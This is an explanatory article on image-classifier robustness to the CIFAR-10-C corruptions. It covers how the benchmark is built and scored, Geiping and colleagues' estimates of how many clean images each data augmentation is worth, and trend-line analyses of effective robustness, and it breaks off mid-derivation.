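# Why more clean training data does not close the gap on CIFAR-10-C, and which augmentations help

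## What does CIFAR-10-C measure, and what is the gap?

CIFAR-10-C is a collection of small photographs that have been deliberately degraded, for example with blur, noise or fog. Researchers use it to measure how much an image classifier's accuracy falls when image quality drops. Networks trained on ordinary photographs lose a good deal of accuracy, and training on more photographs of the same kind does not restore it. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) found that a network trained on 48,000 photographs with blurring scored higher on CIFAR-10-C than networks trained on as many as 192,000 photographs without it.

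### The photographs and the training

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created CIFAR-10, the parent dataset of CIFAR-10-C, by labelling part of a larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Krizhevsky reports in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that it contains 60,000 colour images, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The training set has 50,000 images, and the test set has 10,000, with 1,000 from each class.

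Every image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. That is far fewer than in a modern photograph, and this small size is the main reason the dataset is popular. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) report in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that one training pass over CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with the same number and size of images, takes 18 seconds on a single workstation graphics card. At that speed, a researcher can train dozens of networks and compare them.

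A classifier of this kind is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an image and returns a probability for each class. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, often millions of them. Training means searching for parameter values that make the average penalty over the training set small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its correct label, $n$ the number of images, and $\ell$ a penalty that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability and large when it does not. At each step of the search, the computer calculates the penalty on a batch of images and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard network with about 11 million parameters, for 60,000 steps with 128 images in each. With 48,000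 training images, this uses each image 160 times.

A trained network's accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly, and its error rate is the remainder.

The sum above runs only over training images, so a good test score depends on the test images resembling them. Statisticians describe this in terms of a distribution, which here means the process that produced the photographs, including the choice of objects, the cameras and the method of shrinking the pictures to 32 pixels. CIFAR-10's test images came from the same process as its training images, so they are in-distribution data. An image from a source or process that the training set does not represent is out-of-distribution data. For example, a foggy version of a CIFAR-10 test photograph of a ship is out of distribution if the training set contains no fog, even though it still shows a ship. The term is relative to the training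 set, so adding foggy pictures to that set changes which test images are out of distribution.

The usual way to add such pictures is augmentation, which randomly alters training images but keeps their labels. Geiping and colleagues write it as replacing the pair $(x, y)$ with $(T(x), y)$, where $T$ is a random transformation, typically picked afresh each time the image is used. The two most common augmentations are very mild. One mirrors the picture left to right half of the time. The other adds a border of four blank pixels on each side and cuts out a 32-by-32 window at a random position, which shifts the picture slightly. Many published "standard" or "baseline" networks are trained with both, so their training images are not strictly clean.

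Blurring is an augmentation when a researcher applies it to training images and a corruption when it degrades the test images.

### How the benchmark works

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced CIFAR-10-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* as a smaller version of their main benchmark, ImageNet-C. They made CIFAR-10-C from CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a much larger dataset of full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes. For both benchmarks, a program applies 15 corruptions in four families. Hendrycks and Dietterich also provided one extra corruption per family for researchers to use while developing a method.

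| Family | The 15 test corruptions | Extra corruption for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of these corruptions imitate something that happens to real cameras and files. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a picture taken in poor light, shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete particles, and impulse noise looks like coloured salt and pepper and can result from bit errors. Defocus blur occurs when a lens is out of focus, motion blur when a camera moves quickly, and zoom blur when it moves rapidly towards its subject. Elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions of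 the image, has a less obvious counterpart in photography. Among the extra corruptions, spatter imitates rain or mud on a lens, and Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours that gives more weight to nearer pixels.

Each corruption comes at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). Fifteen corruptions at five severities make 75 versions of every test image, or 750,000 images in CIFAR-10-C. The published files, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) released as *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, hold the 10,000 test images at severity 1, then the same images at severity 2, and so on up to 5. In the notes to their code, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) advise testing on saved files rather than recomputing the corruptions. Several corruptions, including fog, have a random element, so two laboratories that generated their own files would test on slightly different images.

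The same severity level can remove different amounts of information depending on the corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that AlexNet, an early deep network, has an error rate of 43.5% on clean ImageNet images. On ImageNet-C, its error rate averaged over the five severities is 56.5% for changed brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise. An average over all 15 corruptions therefore combines easy cases with very hard ones.

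Researchers still use the benchmark. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that keep adjusting a network while it is in use, lists CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C among the field's standard datasets.

### The corruption gap and the other error measures

What Hendrycks and Dietterich set out to measure is average-case performance. If $C$ is a set of corruptions and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of clean images with their labels, a classifier's corruption robustness is

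$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big]$$

CIFAR-10-C measures corruption robustness, the chance that a network correctly classifies a random image under a random corruption. The corruptions, such as fog, were not designed to fool any network. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, concerns the worst small change that an attacker could devise against one particular network.

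On the benchmark itself the estimate is a plain average of accuracies. Write $A_{\text{clean}}$ for accuracy on the clean test images and $A_{c,s}$ for accuracy under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption gap is the difference:

$$\text{corruption gap} = A_{\text{clean}} - \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} A_{c,s}$$

In a recent study, Siedel and colleagues trained a baseline WideResNet-28-4 with flips and crops but none of the stronger augmentations under study. It labels 94.61% of clean test images correctly and 71.55% of corrupted ones, a gap of 23 percentage points. Its error rate rises from about one image in 19 to more than one in four. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, lists similar accuracies of 94.78% and 73.46% for a wider network of the same design.

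The gap is only informative alongside the clean and corrupted accuracies, because it also shrinks when a network gets worse on clean images. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has an accuracy of 10% on both and a gap of zero. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), which introduces an augmentation that blends several altered copies of an image, reports a less extreme case. For comparison, the paper also tests adversarial training, in which the network trains on images carrying small changes chosen to mislead it. After standard training, a WideResNet had an error rate of 5.2% on clean images and 26.9% on corrupted ones. After adversarial training, the rates were 17.1% and 26.2%. The gap fell from 21.7 points to 9.1, but the network was barely better at recognising corrupted images and much worse at recognising clean ones.

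For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined measures that also allow for some corruptions being harder than others. They divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet. With $E^f_{s,c}$ as the error rate of network $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, and authors usually write it as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's clean error, at every severity:

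$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

Corrupted error minus clean error equals clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy, so the relative corruption error is a network's gap on a given corruption divided by AlexNet's gap on the same corruption.

A network can make fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images and still have a higher relative corruption error, because its error rises more from its clean level. Hendrycks and Dietterich report a corruption error of 80 on Gaussian noise for ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network. AlexNet's average error under that noise is 88.6%, so ResNet-50's is about 71%. On clean images, AlexNet's error is 43.5% and ResNet-50's is 23.9%. The noise therefore adds 45 points to AlexNet's error and 47 to ResNet-50's,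 which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 104. Over all 15 corruptions, its mCE is 76.7 and its relative mCE is 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from better accuracy in general.

Work on CIFAR-10-C usually doesn't normalize error rates by AlexNet's. Hendrycks and colleagues average the raw error rates over corruptions and severities, and Siedel and colleagues do the same with accuracies. Different papers' figures do not always cover the same images. Siedel and colleagues report separate averages for the 15 original corruptions and the full set, while Geiping and colleagues report accuracy at severity 3 only. Their numbers are therefore better suited to comparisons within a paper than between papers.

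### Why researchers should not train on the test corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich let researchers choose their training data but discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions, and they expect anyone who does so to state it clearly. They allow other distortions, such as uniform noise, along with ordinary cropping and mirroring. Researchers can use the four extra corruptions to test a method or choose an augmentation's strength without using the 15 that count toward the benchmark score.

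Without the rule against training on the test corruptions, the test would be easy to beat. The list of corruptions and the code that produces them are public, so anyone could apply them to the 50,000 training images, and the corrupted test images would then be in-distribution. A high score would show only that the network can handle 15 known effects. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how networks handle effects they had not been prepared for. They point out that people handle such effects well, including new Instagram filters.

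*MNIST-C* (2019) introduces a similar benchmark with 15 corruptions of handwritten digits. It also directly tests how much a network gains from the forbidden step of training on the test corruption, using a larger pool of 31 corruptions. For spatter, a small network trained on clean digits reached 97.76% accuracy. Training on the other 30 corruptions left it at 97.74%, while training on spatter itself raised it to 99.05%, removing more than half of the errors. Spatter is a mild corruption on digits, and training on 30 others may well help more with a different corruption, but in this case the whole gain came from training on spatter itself.

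Researchers take some care to follow this rule. Hendrycks and colleagues built AugMix from a standard set of image operations, but left out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and the masking of image patches because these might overlap with the test corruptions. They also used no noise or blur. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) prints in grey the scores of methods trained on any of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, so that readers do not rank them with the rest. The same study compared results on the 15 test corruptions with results on the four extras, because choosing settings by their test scores is a weaker form of fitting the test. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) reverse the usual roles by training some of their networks on the 15 and testing them on the four extras, which keeps the two sets just as separate.

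Geiping and colleagues used Gaussian blur as their blurring augmentation. It is one of the four extra corruptions, so training on it does not break the rule. But it is similar to defocus blur, which is one of the 15 test corruptions, so excluding those 15 by name may not be enough to keep the test unfamiliar to the model.

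## How many extra clean images is an augmentation worth on corrupted images?

Geiping and colleagues found that no number of extra clean images would match the benefit of blurring on corrupted images. They trained networks on between 1,000 and 192,000 clean photographs, fitted a curve of accuracy against dataset size, and used it to estimate how many clean images would give the same accuracy as each augmentation. On corrupted test images, a network trained on 48,000 blurred photographs scored above the whole curve, even where it was extrapolated beyond 192,000 images. Mirroring and shifting, the most common augmentations, instead lowered accuracy on corrupted images to that of a network trained on about 12,000 clean ones.

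### The photographs and the training runs

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few for an experiment like this, so Geiping and colleagues used CINIC-10. *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) introduced this dataset as a larger replacement for CIFAR-10. It has 270,000 images of the same size and in the same ten classes, including all 60,000 from CIFAR-10. The other 210,000 come from ImageNet. Darlow and colleagues matched ImageNet's categories to the ten classes, drew 21,000 images at random for each class and shrank them to 32×32 pixels.

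The two sources are similar, but Darlow and colleagues found slightly different distributions of colour intensity in them. They describe CINIC-10's images as noisier than CIFAR-10's and not always centred on the object. Some labels are also imprecise, and the deer class, for example, contains cows and goats.

Geiping and colleagues removed every CIFAR-10 image from CINIC-10, which kept the benchmark's test images out of the training data. They then deleted exact duplicates and missing files, merged the rest and set aside 10,000 images for validation. This left 193,523 training images, all shrunken ImageNet pictures. They tested each network on the CINIC-10 validation images, which are in-distribution; on the clean CIFAR-10 test images, which come from a slightly different source; and on CIFAR-10-C at severity 3.

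For the clean baseline, Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at 13 dataset sizes. Every run had 60,000 steps, so training went through a set of 1,000 photographs 7,680 times and a set of 192,000 photographs 40 times. Fixing the number of steps means that a larger dataset does not also bring longer training, but it ties the results to one training length. When they varied the number of steps for one augmentation, the general pattern held but the quantities changed.

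The augmentation had a random version and a fixed version. In the random version, the program altered each photograph afresh every time the network saw it, so each of the 48,000 photographs appeared in up to 160 versions. In the fixed version, the program made 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 altered copies of each photograph in advance, and the network trained only on those copies. With one copy per photograph, the training set stayed the same size and only the appearance of the images changed.

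### From accuracy to a number of images

Geiping and colleagues describe the relation between dataset size and accuracy with a power law:

$$f(x) = a x^{-c} + b$$

Here $x$ is the number of photographs and $f(x)$ is the accuracy. For a curve that rises and levels off, $c$ is positive and $a$ is negative. The first term is then the shortfall from $b$, and it shrinks towards zero as $x$ grows, so $b$ is the ceiling, the accuracy the curve approaches with unlimited data.

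Let $f_{\text{ref}}$ be the curve for clean photographs, with constants $a'$, $b'$ and $c'$, and $f_{\text{aug}}$ the curve for an augmentation. The number $y$ of clean photographs that matches $x$ augmented ones is the solution of $f_{\text{ref}}(y) = f_{\text{aug}}(x)$:

$$a' y^{-c'} + b' = f_{\text{aug}}(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big) = \left(\frac{-a'}{\,b' - f_{\text{aug}}(x)\,}\right)^{1/c'}$$

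As the augmented network's accuracy approaches $b'$, the denominator approaches zero and $y$ grows without limit. If the accuracy is above $b'$, the equation has no solution, and Geiping and colleagues write that there is no exchange rate.

The paper reports this quantity in two forms. Its graphs show the number of extra samples:

$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big) - x$$

Its tables show a ratio, the exchange rate. For a network with measured accuracy $A$, trained on $n$ photographs before augmentation, it is

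$$r = \frac{f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(A)}{n}$$

An augmentation with no effect on accuracy has $v = 0$ and $r = 1$, and in general $v = (r-1)\,n$. *How much Data is Augmentation Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop version of the study, reports a rate of 2.54 on CINIC-10 for training on eight randomly cropped copies of each of 48,000 photographs. This training therefore matches using $2.54 \times 48{,}000 = 121{,}920$ clean photographs, of which 73,920 are extra.

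The graphs also depend more on the fitted curve than the tables do, because they use the power law throughout. For the tables, Geiping and colleagues drew straight lines between the measured accuracies of the clean networks and used the power law only for accuracies outside the measured range. With 48,000 base photographs, the largest clean dataset corresponds to a rate of 4.00, so most rates below that are interpolated between real training runs, while higher rates are extrapolated.

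### The rates for 48,000 photographs

The table below gives the exchange rates for random augmentation. The number in brackets is the equivalent number of clean photographs, in thousands, and an asterisk marks an extrapolated rate.

| Augmentation | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 1.88 (90) | 1.66 (80) | 0.63 (30) |
| Vertical flips | 1.25 (60) | 0.68 (33) | 0.11 (5) |
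| Random crops | 2.59 (124) | 1.91 (92) | 0.67 (32) |
| Horizontal flips and crops | 3.79 (182) | 1.94 (93) | 0.25 (12) |
| Colour jitter | 0.93 (45) | 1.08 (52) | 163.08* (7,828) |
| Blur | 0.76 (36) | 1.40 (67) | none |
| Perspective transforms | 2.50 (120) | 4.34* (208) | none |
| AutoAugment | 1.63 (78) | 4.00* (192) | none |
| AugMix | 1.14 (55) | 3.31 (159) | none |
| RandAugment | 2.49 (120) | 4.02* (193) | none |
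| TrivialAugment | 2.12 (102) | 4.78* (229) | none |
| AugMix, flips and crops | 3.74 (180) | 9.01* (432) | none |
| TrivialAugment, flips and crops | 4.00* (192) | 7.60* (365) | none |

Colour jitter randomly changes contrast, hue and brightness. A perspective transform makes the picture look as if it were taken from an angle, and the resampling blurs it slightly. AutoAugment, RandAugment, TrivialAugment and AugMix are policies that combine several simple operations. TrivialAugment, for example, draws at random from a list of 14 changes to colour and geometry.

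Flips and crops are among the best augmentations for in-distribution images, where they make 48,000 photographs as useful as 181,920 clean ones, a gain of 133,920. On CIFAR-10-C, the same training is only as good as training on 12,000 clean photographs, a loss of 36,000. With blur, 48,000 photographs are only as useful as 36,480 clean ones on CINIC-10, a loss of 11,520, but on corrupted images the network trained with blur outperforms every network trained on clean photographs.

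The exact figure of 0.25 for flips and crops is doubtful. With fixed copies in place of random ones, the rate on CIFAR-10-C is between 0.63 and 0.86, or 30,000 to 41,000 photographs. All seven versions of the training score below the clean network, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Flips and crops can, however, help on some unfamiliar images. Geiping and colleagues took one photograph from each CIFAR-10 class and trained networks to recognise rotated versions of those photographs. Flips and crops improved accuracy, although no rotation can produce a mirrored or cropped picture. Whether an augmentation helps out of distribution seems to depend on how the test images differ from the training images.

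Geiping and colleagues explain the in-distribution results by an augmentation's consistency, meaning how closely the altered images resemble real ones from the same source, and its diversity, meaning how many different images it produces. Flips are consistent because mirrored photographs look like ordinary ones, but each photograph has only one mirror image. On the fitted curves, flips keep helping up to about 350,000 photographs. TrivialAugment is diverse but inconsistent. It is worth around 100,000 extra photographs at a base of 50,000, but its benefit then falls off faster. A later study, *Equally Critical* (2025), also finds that the choice of augmentation matters less as data grow. In one of its training strategies, networks with abundant images reached similar accuracy whichever augmentation they used. These results are for clean test images, whereas on corrupted images the inconsistent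 augmentations are worth the most extra clean images.

The single-copy runs show most directly that the kind of image matters more than the number. Replacing each photograph with one TrivialAugment version lowers the rate on CINIC-10 to 0.72, because the network has no more images than before and they look less like the test images. On CIFAR-10-C, the network trained on these 48,000 altered images outperforms one trained on 192,000 clean images, and so does a network trained on 48,000 blurred images. Neither had more images or training steps than the network trained on 48,000 clean photographs.

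### Two ways to read too much into the result

Geiping and colleagues write of the CIFAR-10-C table that extra CINIC-10 data cannot mitigate the shift and that "only training on, e.g. blurred samples, provides robustness to this distortion". In an October newsletter, dblalock (2022) made the stronger claim that augmentations "sometimes beat infinite data".

The table shows that extra clean photographs do improve accuracy on corrupted images. Flips and crops can only be worth 12,000 clean photographs if a network trained on 12,000 does worse than one trained on 48,000. Vertical flips have a rate of 0.11, or about 5,300 photographs, which extends the comparison to a lower point on the same rising curve. There is also some evidence that accuracy keeps rising above 48,000. Training on 32 fixed copies with colour jitter has a rate of 3.08 on CIFAR-10-C, or about 148,000 clean photographs. This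 is within the measured range, so networks with still more clean data scored higher. On the fitted curve, however, accuracy rises towards a ceiling that some augmented networks have already passed.

The "e.g." in the sentence allows for augmentations other than blur, so "only" is not a claim about blur in particular either. In the table, perspective transforms also have no finite exchange rate with random augmentation, and neither do AutoAugment, AugMix, RandAugment and TrivialAugment, with or without flips and crops. The table gives no reason to think that blur is better than these. A missing rate does not show how far above the ceiling a network scored, so two augmentations without a rate could differ by many percentage points.

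Colour jitter's rate on CIFAR-10-C is 16.81 with one fixed copy, 190.76 with two, undefined with four, 16.99 with eight, 7.26 with 16 and 3.08 with 32. With random augmentation it is 163.08, which would mean 7.8 million clean photographs. The rate jumps like this because the formula for $y$ is very sensitive to accuracy near the ceiling. Halving the remaining distance to $b'$ multiplies the number of clean photographs by four if $c'$ is 0.5, and by 16 if $c'$ is 0.25. A small random difference in accuracy can then move that number from the hundreds of thousands into the millions, so jitter's large rates mean only that it brings a network close to the ceiling.

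### Does flatness explain the gains?

Geiping and colleagues also examined whether augmentation helps by changing the solution training reaches. Many researchers associate good generalisation with a flat minimum, a set of parameter values that can change somewhat without increasing the penalty much. To measure flatness, Geiping and colleagues moved a trained network's parameters in random directions until its average penalty on unaugmented images reached 1.0. The flatness score is the average distance moved, adjusted for the scale of the network's filters, and a higher score means a flatter minimum.

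A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images had a flatness score of 11.4. Random flips and crops raised this to 16.3, and adding TrivialAugment raised it to 20.1. The randomness seems to be the main cause of the increase. In another run, the network trained on four fixed versions of each photograph, all placed in the same batch. The images were still altered, but which versions appeared together was no longer random. With flips and crops, flatness fell to 8.2, below the 11.4 without augmentation.

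On CINIC-10, flatness partly explains the exchange rates. For most augmentations, flatter networks also had a larger number of effective extra samples. TrivialAugment was the exception because its networks were flat at every dataset size.

Flatness is a poor explanation for the results on CIFAR-10-C. Flips and crops make the minimum flatter but lower accuracy on corrupted images. Networks trained only on clean images also reach flatter minima as their datasets grow. With enough data, they are about as flat as augmented networks, but they still don't catch up on corrupted images. Geiping and colleagues' other explanation, that augmentation broadens the range of images the network learns from, fits this part of their evidence better.

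### How certain is the ceiling?

The largest clean dataset in the experiment had 192,000 photographs. The claim that no amount of clean data would match blurring extrapolates beyond that size using the fitted value of $b'$. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge this in their notes to the table, where they attribute the conclusion to the power law's predicted behaviour.

A ceiling is hard to estimate from data that stop well short of it. Geiping and colleagues tried several other curve shapes on their CINIC-10 results, using a program that searches for formulas. Two of the formulas it found for clean photographs are, with rounded constants,

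$$f_1(x) = 0.8666 - \frac{10{,}799}{x + 17{,}236}$$

$$f_2(x) = 0.8976\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1.3496}{(0.00016817\,x + 1)^{0.761}}\right)$$

At 48,000 photographs, the first curve gives an accuracy of 70.1% and the second 69.8%. At 192,000, they give 81.5% and 81.7%. With unlimited data, however, the first levels off at 86.7% and the second at 89.8%, so two curves that almost coincide over the measured range can have ceilings about three percentage points apart. Geiping and colleagues found that the choice of curve made little difference to their overall findings on CINIC-10, where most exchange rates are finite. On CIFAR-10-C, that choice could determine whether an exchange rate exists for an augmented network whose accuracy is just above the ceiling.

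Some augmented networks are well above the ceiling, the accuracy expected from unlimited clean photographs. On the fitted curves for CIFAR-10-C, a network trained with TrivialAugment, flips and crops reaches the ceiling at about 3,000 photographs, and its accuracy keeps rising with more. Beyond that point there is no exchange rate, because no number of clean photographs would match the augmented network. At 48,000 photographs, this conclusion would hold even if the ceiling were off by a few points. For blur, the tables do not show how large the margin is, so "more than four times the data" is a safer description than "more than any amount".

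The CIFAR-10-C table also covers only one network, the ResNet-18. Geiping and colleagues repeated their in-distribution tables with three other networks, and blur's rate on CINIC-10 ranged from 0.54 for a ConvMixer to 1.05 for the very small ResNet-8. Its rate on corrupted images may also vary by network.

### Two shifts and one average

When a network is trained on CINIC-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C, the test images are corrupted and also come from a different source than the training images. Adding more ImageNet images cannot remove the difference in source, so part of the ceiling could be due to that difference rather than to noise or blur.

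The clean CIFAR-10 results help to separate the effect of the change of source from that of the corruption, because they involve only the first. Blur has a rate of 1.40 on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 0.76 on CINIC-10. So training on blurred images helps on CIFAR-10 even when the test photographs are sharp, perhaps because the makers of the two datasets shrank their pictures differently. Some of blur's advantage on CIFAR-10-C probably has the same cause.

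The change of source is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because exchange rates are missing only on the corrupted images. On clean CIFAR-10, every augmentation in the study has a finite rate, so enough clean photographs would match any of the augmented networks, at least on the fitted curve. The highest rate is 9.45, for 32 copies made with AugMix, flips and crops, which corresponds to about 454,000 clean photographs. A better test would take all the training photographs from CIFAR-10's own source, but that source does not have 192,000 labelled images. The tables also give exchange rates rather than accuracies, so they can't be used to calculate each network's corruption gap.

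Geiping and colleagues average accuracy over all the corruptions and give no separate figures for noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Four of the 15 test corruptions are blurs. If training on blurred images raised accuracy by 15 points on each of those four and changed nothing else, the average would rise by four points. That might be enough to pass the ceiling, even though accuracy on noise and fog had not improved. A four-point gain on all 15 corruptions would produce the same average.

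The paper also does not specify whether "all transformations" means only the 15 test corruptions or includes the four extra ones. Gaussian blur is one of the extras, so if the average covers all 19, the blur-trained network was tested partly on the same effect it was trained on.

### How strong was the blur?

Geiping and colleagues describe their blur as Gaussian with $\sigma = 3$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, in pixels, of the bell curve that weights neighbouring pixels. A program must also cut off this curve at some window width. In torchaug's *GaussianBlur*, a typical blur function, this width is a required setting, separate from $\sigma$. The paper does not give the width, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to take it from the released code.

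The difference is large on a picture 32 pixels wide. A three-pixel window has weights of about 0.33, 0.35 and 0.33 along each axis, close to a plain average of neighbouring pixels. Its effective standard deviation is about 0.8 pixels, so the picture looks slightly soft. A 19-pixel window includes nearly the whole bell curve and spreads each pixel over more than half the picture's width, which removes most of the detail.

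The results fit the milder blur better. The paper gives a probability of 0.5 for flips and perspective transforms but states no probability for blur, which suggests that the program blurred every training image. A network trained only on heavily blurred images would probably do badly on sharp ones. But this network did as well on CINIC-10 as one trained on 36,480 clean photographs, which is a modest loss.

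Blur at a fixed strength also has no diversity, because every blurred copy of a photograph is identical. The rate on CINIC-10 still falls from 0.76 with one copy to 0.62 with 32, even though the extra copies add nothing new, and longer training may be the reason. The conference paper describes 60,000 steps for every dataset, but the workshop version, which has the same rates for blur, describes at least 40 passes through any set of eight or more copies. For 32 copies, that would mean 480,000 steps. Random blurring shows a similar decline, from 0.76 after 160 passes to 0.69 after 640. On CIFAR-10-C, blur has no finite exchange rate for any number of copies.

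## Have other experiments found that more data narrows the gap?

Other researchers have also found that networks trained on more photographs do better on altered ones, and that the gap can narrow. But most of this improvement seems to come from the networks classifying images better in general. Two experiments varied the number of training photographs but kept their source the same, and tested the networks on foggy images in one case and newly collected photographs in the other. In both, accuracy on the test images rose only as much as the networks' higher accuracy on images like their training data would predict. The evidence for a larger benefit comes from networks trained specifically to resist small changes to images, and from models that differ in much more than their data.

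### Three claims about more data

More data could raise accuracy on corrupted images without narrowing the corruption gap, because accuracy on clean images may rise as much or more. It could also narrow the gap, if corrupted accuracy rises faster than clean accuracy. A better network design might have achieved either result, so neither would show that data has a special effect on robustness. A stronger claim is that more data gives a network effective robustness, meaning higher out-of-distribution accuracy than its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

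Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined the effective robustness of a network $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{ood}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{id}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{id}}$ is accuracy on in-distribution test images and $\text{acc}_{\text{ood}}$ is accuracy on the unfamiliar ones. The function $\beta$ is a trend line, fitted to many ordinary networks, that predicts a network's out-of-distribution accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy.

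Suppose network A classifies 80% of familiar images and 75% of unfamiliar ones correctly, while network B classifies 90% and 76% correctly. If ordinary networks with 80% accuracy on familiar images usually reach 70% on unfamiliar ones, A's effective robustness is $75 - 70 = +5$ points. If those with 90% usually reach 80%, B's is $76 - 80 = -4$ points. B is still more accurate on both kinds of image, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on unfamiliar images when someone modifies a network or its training. They consider a method useful only if both measures are positive.

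The trend line is rarely straight when the axes show plain accuracies, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Researchers therefore stretch the axes, for example with the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the step from 84.1% to 97.7% is as large as the step from 50% to 84.1%.

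A network can move along a straight line on these axes and still have a very different gap at each point. The table below uses an invented line on which corrupted accuracy is always one probit unit below clean accuracy:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{corrupted accuracy}) = \Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy}) - 1$$

| Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Corruption gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
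| 50.0% | 15.9% | 34.1 points | 0 |
| 69.1% | 30.9% | 38.3 points | 0 |
| 84.1% | 50.0% | 34.1 points | 0 |
| 95.0% | 74.0% | 21.0 points | 0 |
| 99.0% | 90.8% | 8.2 points | 0 |

If more data moved a network down this table, its corrupted accuracy would rise at every step. The gap would widen slightly and then shrink by 30 points, all without any effective robustness. A smaller gap after adding data therefore does not show that the data did more than improve the network's general accuracy.

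### Fog has a tight trend line, and Gaussian noise does not

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10-C. They trained about 1,900 models on CIFAR-10, from simple methods such as nearest neighbours to deep convolutional networks, and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy on various shifted test sets.

For fog, 790 models lie close to one straight line on probit axes, where clean accuracy accounts for 99% of the variation in fog accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.990). Miller and colleagues trained three kinds of model on random subsets of CIFAR-10: a linear classifier on raw pixels, a model built on random image features, and a ResNet. The subsets came in six sizes, from 1,000 to 40,000 images, or 2% to 80% of the training set. Larger subsets raised both clean and fog accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line. They also stayed on it when the length of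 training or the networks' settings changed.

More training images therefore raise accuracy in fog, and they can narrow the gap where the line shows fog accuracy rising faster than clean accuracy. But they give no effective robustness to fog, since a network trained on 40,000 images is about as accurate in fog as any other model with the same clean accuracy.

Seven more corruptions follow a line fairly closely, with an $R^2$ of about 0.94 or higher: brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic transformation, spatter and saturation. Spatter and saturation are among the four extra corruptions, so six of the 15 test corruptions, counting fog, follow a line this way. Miller and colleagues found no linear trend for several others. Gaussian noise had one of the weakest fits, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. Most corruptions follow straighter lines on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and they leave the reason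 as an open question.

They offer a simple mathematical model of why a line appears for some shifts and breaks down for noise. In this model there are two classes, and each image is a point in $d$ dimensions. The points of one class form a round cloud centred on $\mu$, those of the other class form a cloud centred on $-\mu$, and both clouds have spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ assigns a point $x$ to a class by the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. Its accuracy is

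$$\text{acc}_{\text{id}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

Now let the shift move the centre to $\alpha\mu + \kappa\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and multiply the spread by $\gamma$. Substituting these values and taking the probit of both sides gives

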